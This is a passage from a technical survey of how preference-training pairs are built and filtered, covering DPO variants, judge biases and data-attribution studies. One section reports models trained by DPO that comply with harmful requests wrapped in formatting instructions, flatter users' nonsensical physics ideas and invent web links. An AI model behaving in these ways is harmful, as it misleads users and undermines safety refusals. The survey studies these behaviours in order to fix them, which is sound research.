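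*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) describes a second way for a model to pick up an irrelevant feature, which works even if chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones as often as they are shorter. Suppose the longer chosen answers are much more accurate than their rejected counterparts, and the shorter ones only slightly more accurate. Once the model has learned something about accuracy, the pairs with longer chosen answers have large margins and therefore little weight. The other pairs then dominate training, and the model learns to prefer short answers. Collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't solve either problem.

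### Length and format

Training on human preferences can also make a model wordier. *BA-DPO* (2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, and found that DPO lengthened the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model by 96 tokens and those of an 8-billion-parameter model by 68. R-DPO, a variant that corrects the loss for length, removed 77% to 89% of this increase. But it overcorrected, and the models then preferred the shorter of two answers.

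LLM judges can also make answers longer. Geng and colleagues found that training on GPT-4o's labels led to answers about 200 characters longer than training on labels based on model size. *Olmo 3* also reports that preference data often encouraged wordiness, and that its developers adjusted their pairs to counter it.

Formatting habits are harder to spot because they can cancel out over a whole dataset. Suppose the larger model, which writes the chosen answers, uses headings in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its chat answers, while the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of both prompts, each model uses headings half the time. Yet by the formula that Curci and colleagues derive, the presence of headings in mathematics, or their absence in chat, is enough to identify the chosen answer in 80% of pairs. The model being trained can distinguish the two kinds of prompt,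 so it can learn both habits.

### Correct answers on the rejected side

Some rejected answers are as good as the chosen one or better. These false negatives are common when a builder rejects the trained model's own answers without checking them. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 long articles, so that it could answer questions about them from memory. They then built preference pairs with reference answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. A judge model rated about two thirds of the rejected answers as factually correct. In a second experiment, about facts that change over time, 85% were correct. As with SPIN, DPO on such pairs mostly teaches the style of the reference answers.

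Their method, Style-Debiased DPO (SD-DPO), keeps the false negatives but reverses their labels:

1. The judge, GPT-5 mini, scores how far the rejected answer agrees with the chosen one on the facts, from 0 to 1. If the chosen answer alone can't settle the matter, the judge also sees the source document.
2. Pairs with a score below 0.5 have a wrong rejected answer, and the model trains on them as usual.
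3. In all other pairs, the model's own answer becomes the preferred one.
4. The reversed pairs get a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer.

If two of five rejected answers are wrong, the reversed pairs get a weight of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If the style difference is the same in every pair, the two ordinary pairs push the model towards the reference style with a strength of 2, and the three reversed pairs push it back with a strength of 3 × 2/3 = 2. The style effects cancel, and the two factual corrections remain. Deleting the three false negatives instead of reversing them would leave the push towards the reference style in place.

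The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is constant. An additional penalty keeps the model's correct answers from becoming less likely than they were at the start.

| Training | Questions about articles (% correct) | Changing facts (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.2 | 88.5 |
| DPO | 56.5 | 73.8 |
| SD-DPO | 59.2 | 98.2 |

On changing facts, DPO made performance considerably worse, while SD-DPO improved it by a large margin. Two other models showed the same pattern, although Yamamoto and Kawahara ran this experiment with only one random seed. The gain on the articles is less certain, because the table gives the best checkpoint of each run, and over three seeds SD-DPO averaged 58.6 with a standard deviation of 1.75. SamPO, which corrects only for length, reached 57.3, so length was probably just part of the problem.

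Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute the gain to the reversed labels, noting that accuracy fell from 59.2% to 55.8% without them. However, the run without reversal used twice the learning rate, and at that rate SD-DPO reached only 56.6%. Their better evidence is a search over nine combinations of filters and learning rates for ordinary DPO, none of which gained more than 0.6 points. Neither experiment tests whether the model follows constraints.

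Moya and colleagues deliberately create ties, which are pairs without a real difference. They change the style of a good answer while keeping its content, and train on the two versions with each preferred half the time. As with forward and reversed pairs, the opposite labels counteract any general preference, so training on a tie moves its margin towards 0. A tie has no effect if its margin is already 0, so they first run ordinary DPO and then select the ties with the largest margins in either direction. Training on these ties reduced the model's reliance on irrelevant features about as much as training on a larger number of randomly chosen ties. Unlike SD-DPO, the method requires the builder to know which features to vary.

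### Building pairs around one criterion

A builder can also decide in advance how the two answers should differ. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written criterion such as "cite primary sources". Its method, CAPS, has a language model write prompts for which the criterion might matter, then collects 20 answers to each prompt from several models.

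Two judges score every answer from 1 to 10. One is given the criterion and scores only how well the answer meets it. The other scores overall quality without it. Two filters then use these scores.

The activation test checks whether the criterion matters for a prompt. It compares the blind judge's scores for answers that meet the criterion with those for answers that don't. The difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation within the groups, must lie between 0.5 and 2. If the averages are 8 and 7 and the standard deviation is 1, the result is 1 and the prompt passes. A request to write a poem would probably fail the test for a criterion about sources.

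The attribution ratio applies to individual pairs. With $\Delta_A$ for the gap in the criterion score and $\Delta_B$ for the gap in the blind score, it is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)}$$

and must be at least 0.6. Suppose the two answers score 9 and 4 on the criterion, and 8 and 6 with the blind judge. The ratio is 5/5 = 1, so the pair passes. If they score 8 and 6 on the criterion but 9 and 4 with the blind judge, the ratio is 2/5 = 0.4. Something other than the criterion probably explains most of that quality gap, and the filter removes the pair.

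However, the ratio can't rule out a length effect. In the first pair, the chosen answer might cite its sources and also be twice as long. The ratio would be 1 even if the blind judge had rewarded only length.

Wang and colleagues compared DPO on 20,000 of these pairs with DPO on 35,000 human-annotated pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The table shows strict accuracy:

| Training | Qwen3-8B, IFEval | Qwen3-8B, IFBench | Qwen3-14B, IFEval | Qwen3-14B, IFBench |
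|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 25.7 | 85.4 | 27.7 |
| 35,000 HelpSteer3 pairs | 84.5 | 32.3 | 85.0 | 34.7 |
| 20,000 CAPS pairs | 86.3 | 35.0 | 87.4 | 38.3 |

CAPS also did better on loose accuracy in all four cases. But each result comes from a single training run, and the leads on IFBench are close to the benchmark's sampling error of almost 3 points.

The synthetic pairs still depended on human work, because Wang and colleagues extracted the criteria from the HelpSteer3 comparisons. When they limited CAPS to 5,000 criteria, 6,500 synthetic pairs only modestly outperformed 10,000 human-annotated ones.

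A more controlled experiment kept the pool of answers the same and varied only how the pairs were selected. On Qwen3-8B, random pairs raised IFBench to 29.7, pairs selected by one judge to 31.0 or 31.7, and the full method to 35.0. Selection therefore seems to matter, as well as the quality of the models that wrote the answers. Even a medical version with only 2,000 pairs took Wang and colleagues 5.4 million judge calls, at an estimated cost of $1,600 to $1,900.

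### Revising one answer to make the other

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLAIR, a method that avoids unrelated answers. The model being trained writes the rejected answer, and a stronger model makes small improvements to it to produce the chosen answer.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser. For comparison, they paired the same model's answers with answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch. They also built pairs from two of the model's own answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Overlap in the table is the number of distinct tokens the two answers share, divided by the number in either. The other columns show the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, in its versions from June and August 2024:

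| Preference pairs | Overlap | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer, revised (CLAIR) | 43% | +0.6 | +5.1 | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Own answer, new GPT-4 Turbo answer | 24% | −5.0 | −3.1 | −1.7 | −4.9 |
| Two own answers, judged | 39% | +4.0 | +5.2 | +4.7 | +5.4 |

APO-zero is a loss that separately rewards raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected answer. Each figure is the best result from 18 checkpoints.

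The first two rows have the same rejected answers, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote or revised all the chosen ones. With DPO, training on the revised answers gave accuracy 5.6 and 8.2 points higher than training on the new ones. SFT on the new answers improved accuracy by 2.5 and 5.1 points, so the answers themselves were useful. DPO on those answers lowered accuracy, probably because the model learned irrelevant differences between its own writing and GPT-4 Turbo's.

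CLAIR outperformed judged pairs of the model's own answers only with APO-zero, not with ordinary DPO. The revisions were also less minimal than the method's name suggests. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected a count of Paris restaurants from two to three but also added praise for the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". DPO on the CLAIR pairs lengthened the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 by 966 characters, compared with 341 for DPO on the judged pairs. Neither test measures compliance with constraints.

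A revision can also fail to improve the answer. Gallego (2024), in *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs*, had the open model Mixtral criticize and revise its own answers for safety, and about 18% of the revisions failed a safety check. Refined DPO scores both versions and uses the scores to weight the two possible labels:

$$\ell = -\tau\log\sigma(m) - (1-\tau)\log\sigma(-m)$$

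Here $m$ is the usual DPO margin for preferring the revision, and $\tau$ is the revision's score divided by the sum of the two scores. If the revision scores 4 and the original 1, $\tau$ is 0.8. If they score the same, $\tau$ is 0.5 and the pair is a tie. An alternative version sets $\tau$ to 1 if the revision scores higher and 0 otherwise, so the label is reversed even when the scores are equal.

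With refined DPO instead of ordinary DPO, the share of safe responses rose from 94% to 98% for one model and from 86% to 96% for another. The same GPT-3.5 model supplied the training scores and graded the results, which may have favoured refined DPO. In a task closer to instruction following, the system prompt specified an honest assistant, while the user asked the model to play a character. GPT-4 gave the top score for following the system prompt to 82.6% of responses after refined DPO and 76.5% after ordinary DPO.

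CLAIR limits how much the answers differ but doesn't verify that the revision is better, while Refined DPO scores the revision but doesn't limit differences in length or style. One could combine the methods by asking for small revisions and then scoring them.

### Finding out what a dataset teaches

Some unintended lessons affect behaviour that nobody thought to test. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that after DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests that it had refused after SFT, but only if they came with a writing or formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

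To find the pairs responsible, the Goodfire researchers compared the model's internal activations for the harmful answers and the earlier refusals. They then looked for preference pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in a similar way. The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful or explicit requests with detailed instructions on tone and format. In each of the top examples, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO:

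| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Reverse the labels of those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 generator models | 84% |

Removing the highest-ranked pairs didn't lower the IFEval score, so the model didn't need them to follow ordinary instructions. Reversing the labels of these pairs slightly reduced performance in mathematics. The last row suggests that recurring patterns in the responses of a few generators caused much of the problem.

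That method needs a trained model that already shows the unwanted behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such behaviour before DPO. They studied Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3. They could test their predictions because Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the individual pairs and intermediate versions of its models.

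Bhalla and colleagues passed both answers in each pair through a model that had completed SFT. They identified what the answers contained with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activations into features that often match recognizable concepts. They then grouped the pairs by topic and measured which features were more common in the chosen answers. These differences explained 90% of the variation in how DPO training changed the features in Llama-3.1-8B. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, explaining 58% of the variation.

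| Behaviour after DPO | Pairs that encouraged it | Effect of the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with more harmful requests | Chosen answer complies, often within a fictional story; rejected answer refuses | Best method restored refusals and kept much of the gain in general ability |
| Uses more bold text, tables and emoji | Chosen answers have more formatting | Close to the level before DPO, but correcting one habit also reduced others |
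| Invents web links | Requests for resources on sensitive topics | Partial but statistically reliable reduction |
| Praises the user's nonsensical physics ideas | Speculative physics questions | No statistically reliable reduction |

The most reliable fix for harmful compliance was reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward implied by DPO, so the model is rewarded less for learning that concept. Reward shaping worked fairly consistently on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A stronger correction could make a model refuse more harmful requests than it had before DPO.

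Behaviour tied to rare prompts was harder to change. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a group of fan-fiction requests in which characters' flatulence kills the fish in a pond. The chosen answers were detailed versions of the scene, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. Filtering out questionable fan fiction did not fully stop DPO from encouraging the model to write it. Bhalla and colleagues found many more examples of this kind in the SFT data, so the model may have already learned the behaviour before DPO.

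### Checks before training

A builder should first check that the rejected answers are worse than the chosen ones. In the experiments above, about 18% of Gallego's revisions failed the safety check, and two thirds of the model's own answers about articles were correct. Where no program can check the requirement, a judge can compare the answers with the prompt and any source document. Removing good answers that were wrongly labeled as rejected prevents the model from unlearning them, but the remaining pairs may still differ in style.

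A judge can then compare the answers without knowing which one is supposed to be better or what the pair should teach. In CAPS, this step removed prompts for which meeting the criterion made no difference to quality. The builder should also test the judge on pairs where the correct answer is shorter and on pairs where it is longer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length bias in every reward model it tested. An older one favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalized length so much that they could prefer a short wrong answer to a longer correct one.

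The builder should compare lengths last, because removing false negatives can change the length balance. LLM-jp-4's limit of 1.5 on the length ratio excludes extreme pairs, but a dataset in which every chosen answer is 1.4 times as long as the rejected one would pass, and length would still predict every label. The builder therefore also needs to count, for each type of prompt, how often the chosen answer is longer and how often it has more bold text, headings or lists.

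Good answers sometimes have to be longer, so the two answers in a pair don't always need to be the same length. In the sunlight example, the builder can easily avoid the extra length by copying the chosen answer and changing "minutes" to "hours". Both answers then have 20 words and differ only in the travel time. Answers this similar may cause likelihood displacement, so the builder should watch for it during training.

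## Whether the chosen or the rejected answer does the work

Checking and repairing rejected answers helps only if those answers affect the result. Pan and colleagues argue that they usually have little effect, and that the quality of the chosen answers limits how good the model can become. They say a wide quality gap between chosen and rejected answers helps mainly because builders who look for one tend to end up with better chosen answers.

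### Rejecting a fair sample of the model's answers

Part of their case is a proof about what they call online DPO. In this setup, the chosen answers are good and stay fixed, while the model being trained writes a new rejected answer at every step, with no check that it is worse than the chosen one.

The proof starts from $\sigma(-m)$, the weight that the DPO gradient gives to both answers. For small margins,

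$$\sigma(-m) \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$$

With a constant weight of ½, the downward pushes on the rejected answers cancel on average. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.7 and the step size is 1, training lowers the token's score by 0.3 when the model samples it and raises the score by 0.7 when the model samples any other token. The model samples the token 70% of the time, so the average change is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Only the upward push on the chosen answer remains, which is the SFT gradient multiplied by β/2.

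The term $m/4$ contributes a slight reweighting of the SFT gradient and a penalty for leaving the reference model. Together they give

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

With β = 0.1, the penalty has a coefficient of only 0.05, so the model is almost doing ordinary SFT.

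The approximation needs a small β because it holds only for small margins. At a margin of 0.7 it gives 0.325, close to the exact 0.33. At a margin of 5 it gives −0.75, which would mean training against the chosen answer. Even with β = 0.1, two 500-token answers reach a margin of 5 once their log-ratios differ by 0.1 per token, so a small β doesn't guarantee a small margin late in training.

The cancellation also requires the rejected answers to be a fair sample of what the model currently writes. It fails if a judge picks the worst samples as the rejected answers or if a smaller model writes them. The proof therefore applies roughly to SPIN, but not to most other ways of making synthetic rejected answers.

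### Varying one side at a time

Pan and colleagues also ran experiments on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, using 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a collection of crowdsourced conversations. They gathered five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low or worst. They trained for two epochs with β = 0.1 and averaged three runs. These are the UltraFeedback results, with the gap in reward-model points:

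| Chosen | Rejected | Gap | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 74.3 | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 77.4 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 76.9 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 76.7 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 76.0 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 77.0 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 75.8 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 76.5 | 25.8 |

The AlpacaEval 2 scores support the claim well. Improving the chosen answers from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected answers from high to worst added 2.9. Better chosen answers also widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers, but this can't explain the difference, because the pairs "best over low" and "low over worst" have similar gaps and their scores are 8.7 points apart.

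IFEval shows no such pattern. Changing the chosen answers from low to best added 0.9 points, and changing the rejected answers from high to worst added 1.4. All seven scores lie within 1.6 points of each other, so neither the chosen nor the rejected answers made much difference. Pan and colleagues see no steady trend as the rejected answers get worse, but on UltraFeedback both scores rise at every step.

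With Open Assistant 2, all seven mixtures lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to between 66.5 and 72.7, with the lowest score coming from low-quality chosen answers. Continued SFT on the best answers gave 71.5, which suggests that the answers caused the drop, rather than DPO. AlpacaEval 2 rose in every case, to between 15.2 and 20.9. The quality of the chosen answers clearly mattered for instruction following here, since better ones led to a smaller drop in IFEval.

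### Changing the gap

In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen answers separately from the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers. When they improved the chosen answers and kept the gap about the same, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by 8.7 points with a large gap and 7.1 with a small one. IFEval scores rose by 3.1 and 1.9 points, respectively. To keep the gap constant, they had to improve the rejected answers as well, so the better chosen answers may not account for all of the gains.

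They then kept the chosen answers identical and swapped in worse rejected ones:

| Chosen answers | Change in gap | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better set | 1.9 to 3.5 | 76.5 to 76.9 | 31.6 to 33.0 |
| Weaker set | 1.3 to 4.5 | 74.2 to 75.1 | 28.4 to 29.2 |

The wider gap between chosen and rejected answers added only 1.4 and 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. This is the clearest evidence that, once the rejected answers are somewhat worse than the chosen ones, making them even worse helps little.

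However, reward scores don't capture everything that affects IFEval. In one dataset from this experiment, the chosen answers averaged −5.2 and the rejected ones −8.6. The "low over worst" dataset in the first table has nearly the same averages, −4.9 and −8.5. Yet IFEval was 73.8 after training on the dataset from this experiment and 76.5 after training on "low over worst". That 2.7-point difference is larger than any between the DPO runs in the first table. It may depend on which models wrote the answers, because the two experiments drew on different pools.

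### The same good answers with and without fixed negatives

Pan and colleagues tested their proof by comparing online DPO with continued SFT, and reported the results separately from those for fixed rejected answers. All these runs used the best UltraFeedback answers, so it is useful to put them side by side:

| Training on the best UltraFeedback answers | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 12.7 |
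| Continued SFT | 74.1 | 35.8 |
| Online DPO | 74.5 | 37.6 |
| DPO, fixed high-quality rejected answers | 76.0 | 33.6 |
| DPO, fixed worst rejected answers | 77.4 | 36.5 |

Online DPO and SFT gave similar results, as expected from the proof. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT also came close to DPO with the worst rejected answers, at 23.1 points against 23.8. But SFT didn't improve the IFEval score, while DPO with the worst rejected answers raised it by 3.1 points. This suggests that fixed rejected answers can improve instruction following even when imitating the chosen answers doesn't.

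The comparison can't prove it. SFT used twice DPO's peak learning rate and a slightly different optimizer setting, so it may have lost some of the model's earlier ability to follow constraints. Online DPO is a fairer comparison because it has the same loss as the runs with fixed negatives, and it still scored 2.9 points lower than DPO with the worst answers. But these results come from one starting model and a test of 541 prompts, and Pan and colleagues don't report how much the three runs varied. On Open Assistant 2, the same three methods scored 71.5, 71.8 and 72.3, so fixed negatives added less than one point there.

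Another of their experiments suggests that the source of the rejected answers matters. They replaced the rejected answers in 10% of pairs with the SFT model's own answers, each the best of eight samples. AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger change than they had found by varying the quality of the rejected answers, while IFEval barely changed (76.9 to 76.7). Their procedure would have swapped the two answers whenever the model's own scored higher, but they report the same chosen answers for both datasets.

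### Why a model can outgrow its chosen answers

In Geng and colleagues' delta learning experiments, the same starting model ended up following constraints far better than Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote its chosen answers. GPT-4o rated those answers at only 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the chosen answers in the original Tülu 3 data. These results contradict Pan and colleagues, who consider it unreasonable to expect a model to write answers much better than the chosen ones.

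The disagreement may come from the theory's assumption that the probability of each answer changes independently. In a real network, what the model learns from one pair can also affect the probabilities of answers that never appear in the data.

Suppose a prompt has three requirements. The chosen answer meets two and the rejected one meets one, and no answer in the data meets all three. DPO then widens the difference between their log-ratios to 1. If the answers move independently, the chosen one might gain 0.5 and the rejected one lose 0.5 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Now suppose instead that the model has a single adjustable number, $v$, and multiplies an answer's probability by $e^v$ for every requirement it meets. DPO creates the same difference by raising $v$ from 0 to 1:

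| | Meets one | Meets two | Meets all three | Average met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.6 |
| DPO, answers move independently | 29% | 62% | 9% | 1.8 |
| SFT to convergence, shared number | 26% | 47% | 26% | 2.0 |
| DPO, shared number | 21% | 47% | 32% | 2.1 |

With the shared number, answers that meet all three requirements become three times as common, though none appeared in training. SFT stops when the model's answers meet as many requirements on average as the chosen answers do, and it would lower the average of a model that already met more than two. DPO keeps raising $v$ because the chosen answer always meets one more requirement than the rejected answer. For the same reason, DPO can overshoot, as it did in the experiment with bold sections.

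*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO with a more general model of this kind. In it, each answer has many features, and training on a pair moves the language model along the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer's features. The rejected answer therefore matters as much as the chosen one in setting the direction of learning.

### Whether better chosen answers stop helping

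The other possible explanation is that many of Pan and colleagues' chosen answers were below the level at which Geng and colleagues saw saturation, which was about the quality of the trained model's own answers. The quality of the chosen answers would then have seemed to matter most.

SFT moves a model towards the answers it imitates, so the SFT results roughly indicate how good those answers were compared with the model's own. SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers left IFEval almost unchanged, so those answers probably followed constraints about as well as the model's own. The quality of the chosen answers hardly affected IFEval on UltraFeedback, which is consistent with saturation. It did matter on Open Assistant 2, where the answers were apparently worse than the model's own.

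Saturation doesn't explain the AlpacaEval 2 results. SFT on the best answers nearly tripled that score, so those answers must have been far above the model's level, yet moving from high-quality to best chosen answers still added 5.6 points. Geng and colleagues saw levelling off in an average of 11 tests, which could hide continued gains on one of them. Better chosen answers may therefore keep improving how judges rate the model after they stop improving most of its other abilities.

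### Gaps that are too small or too large

The rejected answer has a much larger effect when it is nearly as good as the chosen one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had four models write 200 answers to each prompt and scored the answers with a reward model. For each prompt, they calculated the mean score μ and the standard deviation σ. They picked the answers with scores closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, along with the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and trained each model on all 21 possible pairings.

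With the chosen answer at μ + 2σ, moving the rejected answer from μ + σ to μ − 2σ raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score by 13.5 points, from 34.63% to 48.18%. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave about 3 points less than the best result, though it produced the lowest training loss, so the model had learned to tell those pairs apart without improving as much. Better chosen answers helped as long as the rejected answer was at μ − 2σ.

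For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend the best of many samples as the chosen answer and the worst of five as the rejected one. They treat the worst of five as a substitute for μ − 2σ, but in a normal distribution it lies on average only about 1.2σ below the mean. The recipe still worked, so the rejected answer's exact position probably matters less than avoiding near-ties and the very worst answers.

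*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that a moderate gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers worked best, using Tülu-3-8B-SFT and answers from 17 models. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 9. Training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 beat training on pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.3 points on average, and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.4 points. With the same distribution of gaps, pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 beat pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by 9.4 points. This supports the view that the quality of the chosen answer matters, though the rejected answers were better too because the gaps were the same. When He and colleagues added these rules to a dataset one at a time, selecting for a moderate gap added 0.5 points and selecting for higher scores added 1.4.

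All these studies found that a gap can be too small. Very large gaps lowered scores for He and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues but did no harm in the other two sets of experiments. One reason for the difference may be how unusual the rejected answers were. The worst of 200 samples is an answer the model almost never gives, so training against it corrects little. None of these gaps measures compliance with constraints, and neither of the 2025 studies that favour moderate gaps reports a separate IFEval score.

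### Who wrote the rejected answer

The source of the rejected answers can matter more than their score. He and colleagues compared three ways of pairing the trained model's own answers with those of other models. ArenaHard and WildBench use LLM judges, while LiveBench has questions with known answers:

| Preference pairs | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 |
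| Own answers on either side | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| Own answers always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 |
| Own answers always rejected | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 |

When the model's own answers were always on the rejected side, almost all the benefit disappeared, even though the chosen answers had high scores. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned to distinguish answers by their source instead of their quality. The good AlpacaEval 2 result for online DPO is compatible with this, because online DPO rejects a fresh, unselected sample at every step, so the updates against the model's own style cancel out. He and colleagues used a set of low-scoring rejected answers fixed in advance, so the updates could add up.

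Curci and colleagues saw a similar failure with OLMo 2 1B. Training on the original judged data, with answers from many models, raised its IFEval score by 7.8 points. When a single pair of models wrote all the answers, the score fell by 0.3 points on average across five model pairs, although models as strong as Qwen3 32B wrote some of the chosen answers. Across their experiments, models trained on data from a single model pair ranked their training pairs correctly far more often than models trained on the judged data. In one set of answer pairs, formatting alone perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems.

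Cai and colleagues ran the most direct test of how rejected answers affect results. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming and mathematics, first with SFT and then with DPO. For each model, they changed only the source of the rejected answers, keeping the prompts, chosen answers and training settings the same. All the rejected answers were wrong. In programming, rejected answers from smaller models always led to better results than rejected answers from the model being trained. The 14B model scored 3.1 points higher in programming and 1.9 points higher in mathematics with rejected answers from a 3B model than with those from its own original version.

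They also replaced the rejected answers with random text of the same length. At three of the four model sizes, DPO with this text did little better than continued SFT on the chosen answers, so simply having some text to reject is not enough. Real rejected answers to other prompts worked better than random text at every size, by up to 1.3 points, and even real code with its tokens shuffled worked somewhat better. Part of the benefit therefore came from text typical of the task and didn't depend on a particular mistake in answering the prompt.

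One result suggests that a rejected answer can be too probable. Cai and colleagues took several wrong answers from the same source and selected either the more or the less probable ones under the reference model. With answers from a 1.5B model, training on the less probable ones gave 63.1% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for the more probable ones. Cai and colleagues suggest that highly probable wrong answers share too much with correct ones to provide a useful contrast. Random text is even less probable and barely helped, so the best rejected answers seem to be more probable than random text but less probable than the model's most typical mistakes. These experiments tested only programming and mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. A nearly correct answer may be more useful for teaching a model to follow precise instructions, such as writing three bullet points rather than two.

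## Supervised fine-tuning compared with preference training on instruction-following tests

A developer with a set of good answers has to decide whether to make rejected ones at all, since SFT needs only the good ones. Four runs from the same starting model would settle the matter for a given dataset, as in this invented example:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 70 |
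| More SFT on the chosen answers | 72 |
| DPO on the chosen and rejected answers | 77 |
| DPO on the same pairs with shuffled labels | 71 |

DPO gained seven points, and SFT on the chosen answers alone gained two, five fewer. For the last run, the developer swapped the labels in a random half of the pairs. The labels then no longer indicated which answer was better, so the model should have hardly changed. It gained one point, which shows how much a score can move for unrelated reasons. The developer could instead reverse every label, which should make the model worse if the labels matter.

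All the runs need the same prompts, chosen answers and number of passes over them. The learning rate should differ between SFT and DPO, usually by a lot. *Got Compute, but No Data* (Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo, 2025), for example, used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, which is forty times lower. A fair comparison tries the same number of settings for each method and picks the best using prompts outside the test. Compute is harder to equalize, because DPO processes two answers for every one in SFT.

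The runs also need repeating. Suppose two models get different results on 81 of IFEval's 541 prompts, each passing some that the other fails. Chance would typically shift the difference between their scores by about 9 prompts (the square root of 81), or 1.7 points. A lead of less than about 3.3 points could easily be luck, even before counting the variation between training runs.

### Two tests from 2024

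In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did three of the four runs, though not on identical data. They had Llama 2 70B answer new prompts and score its own answers out of 5. Adding 11,254 answers with a perfect score to the SFT data brought no gain. The model trained with these answers won 29% of comparisons with the SFT model and lost 30%, and the rest were ties. DPO on pairs of the model's own higher- and lower-scoring answers worked much better. The resulting model won 49.2% of comparisons with the SFT model and lost 14.5%.

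The chosen answers came from the model itself, so imitating them could teach it little. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues examined the opposite case, testing whether AI feedback improves a model more than SFT on a strong model's answers. Developers at the time often used GPT-3.5's answers for SFT and then had the stronger GPT-4 judge the preference pairs. When Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4's answers for SFT instead, SFT alone matched or beat the full procedure. Much of the apparent benefit of preference training had come from comparing it with SFT on weaker answers.

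The two results are compatible, because SFT competes well with preference training only when the chosen answers are much better than the model's own. Both studies relied on judges' preferences, so neither shows whether the models followed the constraints in a prompt.

### Gains without an SFT control

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent gain on IFEval. The paper describes a multilingual model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch and then given SFT and one epoch of DPO. DPO raised its IFEval score from 40.7 to 56.2. The improvement was specific to following constraints, since no other score in the comparison rose by more than 1.7 points. GSM8K, for instance, went from 54.9 to 56.4.

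The cause of this gain is less clear. The preference data were the Tülu 3 mixture for 8B models, in which other models wrote most of both the chosen and the rejected answers. Podolskiy and colleagues used their own SFT model's answers as rejected responses for only about 5% of the data, and they report no run without those answers. The mixture also includes Persona IF, a set of pairs that the Tülu 3 developers built to teach models to follow precise constraints. The chosen answers in those pairs follow the kind of instruction that IFEval tests, so SFT on them might have produced much of the same gain, but nobody ran that comparison.

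Zosa and colleagues started from a similar score with a much larger model, Poro 34B. Their SFT data were about 4,700 English conversations and 4,400 Finnish translations. For DPO, they took pairs of model-written answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with helpfulness scores, and had Poro translate them too. They tested the models on IFEval in both languages, leaving out 31 prompts that ask for an answer in some other language:

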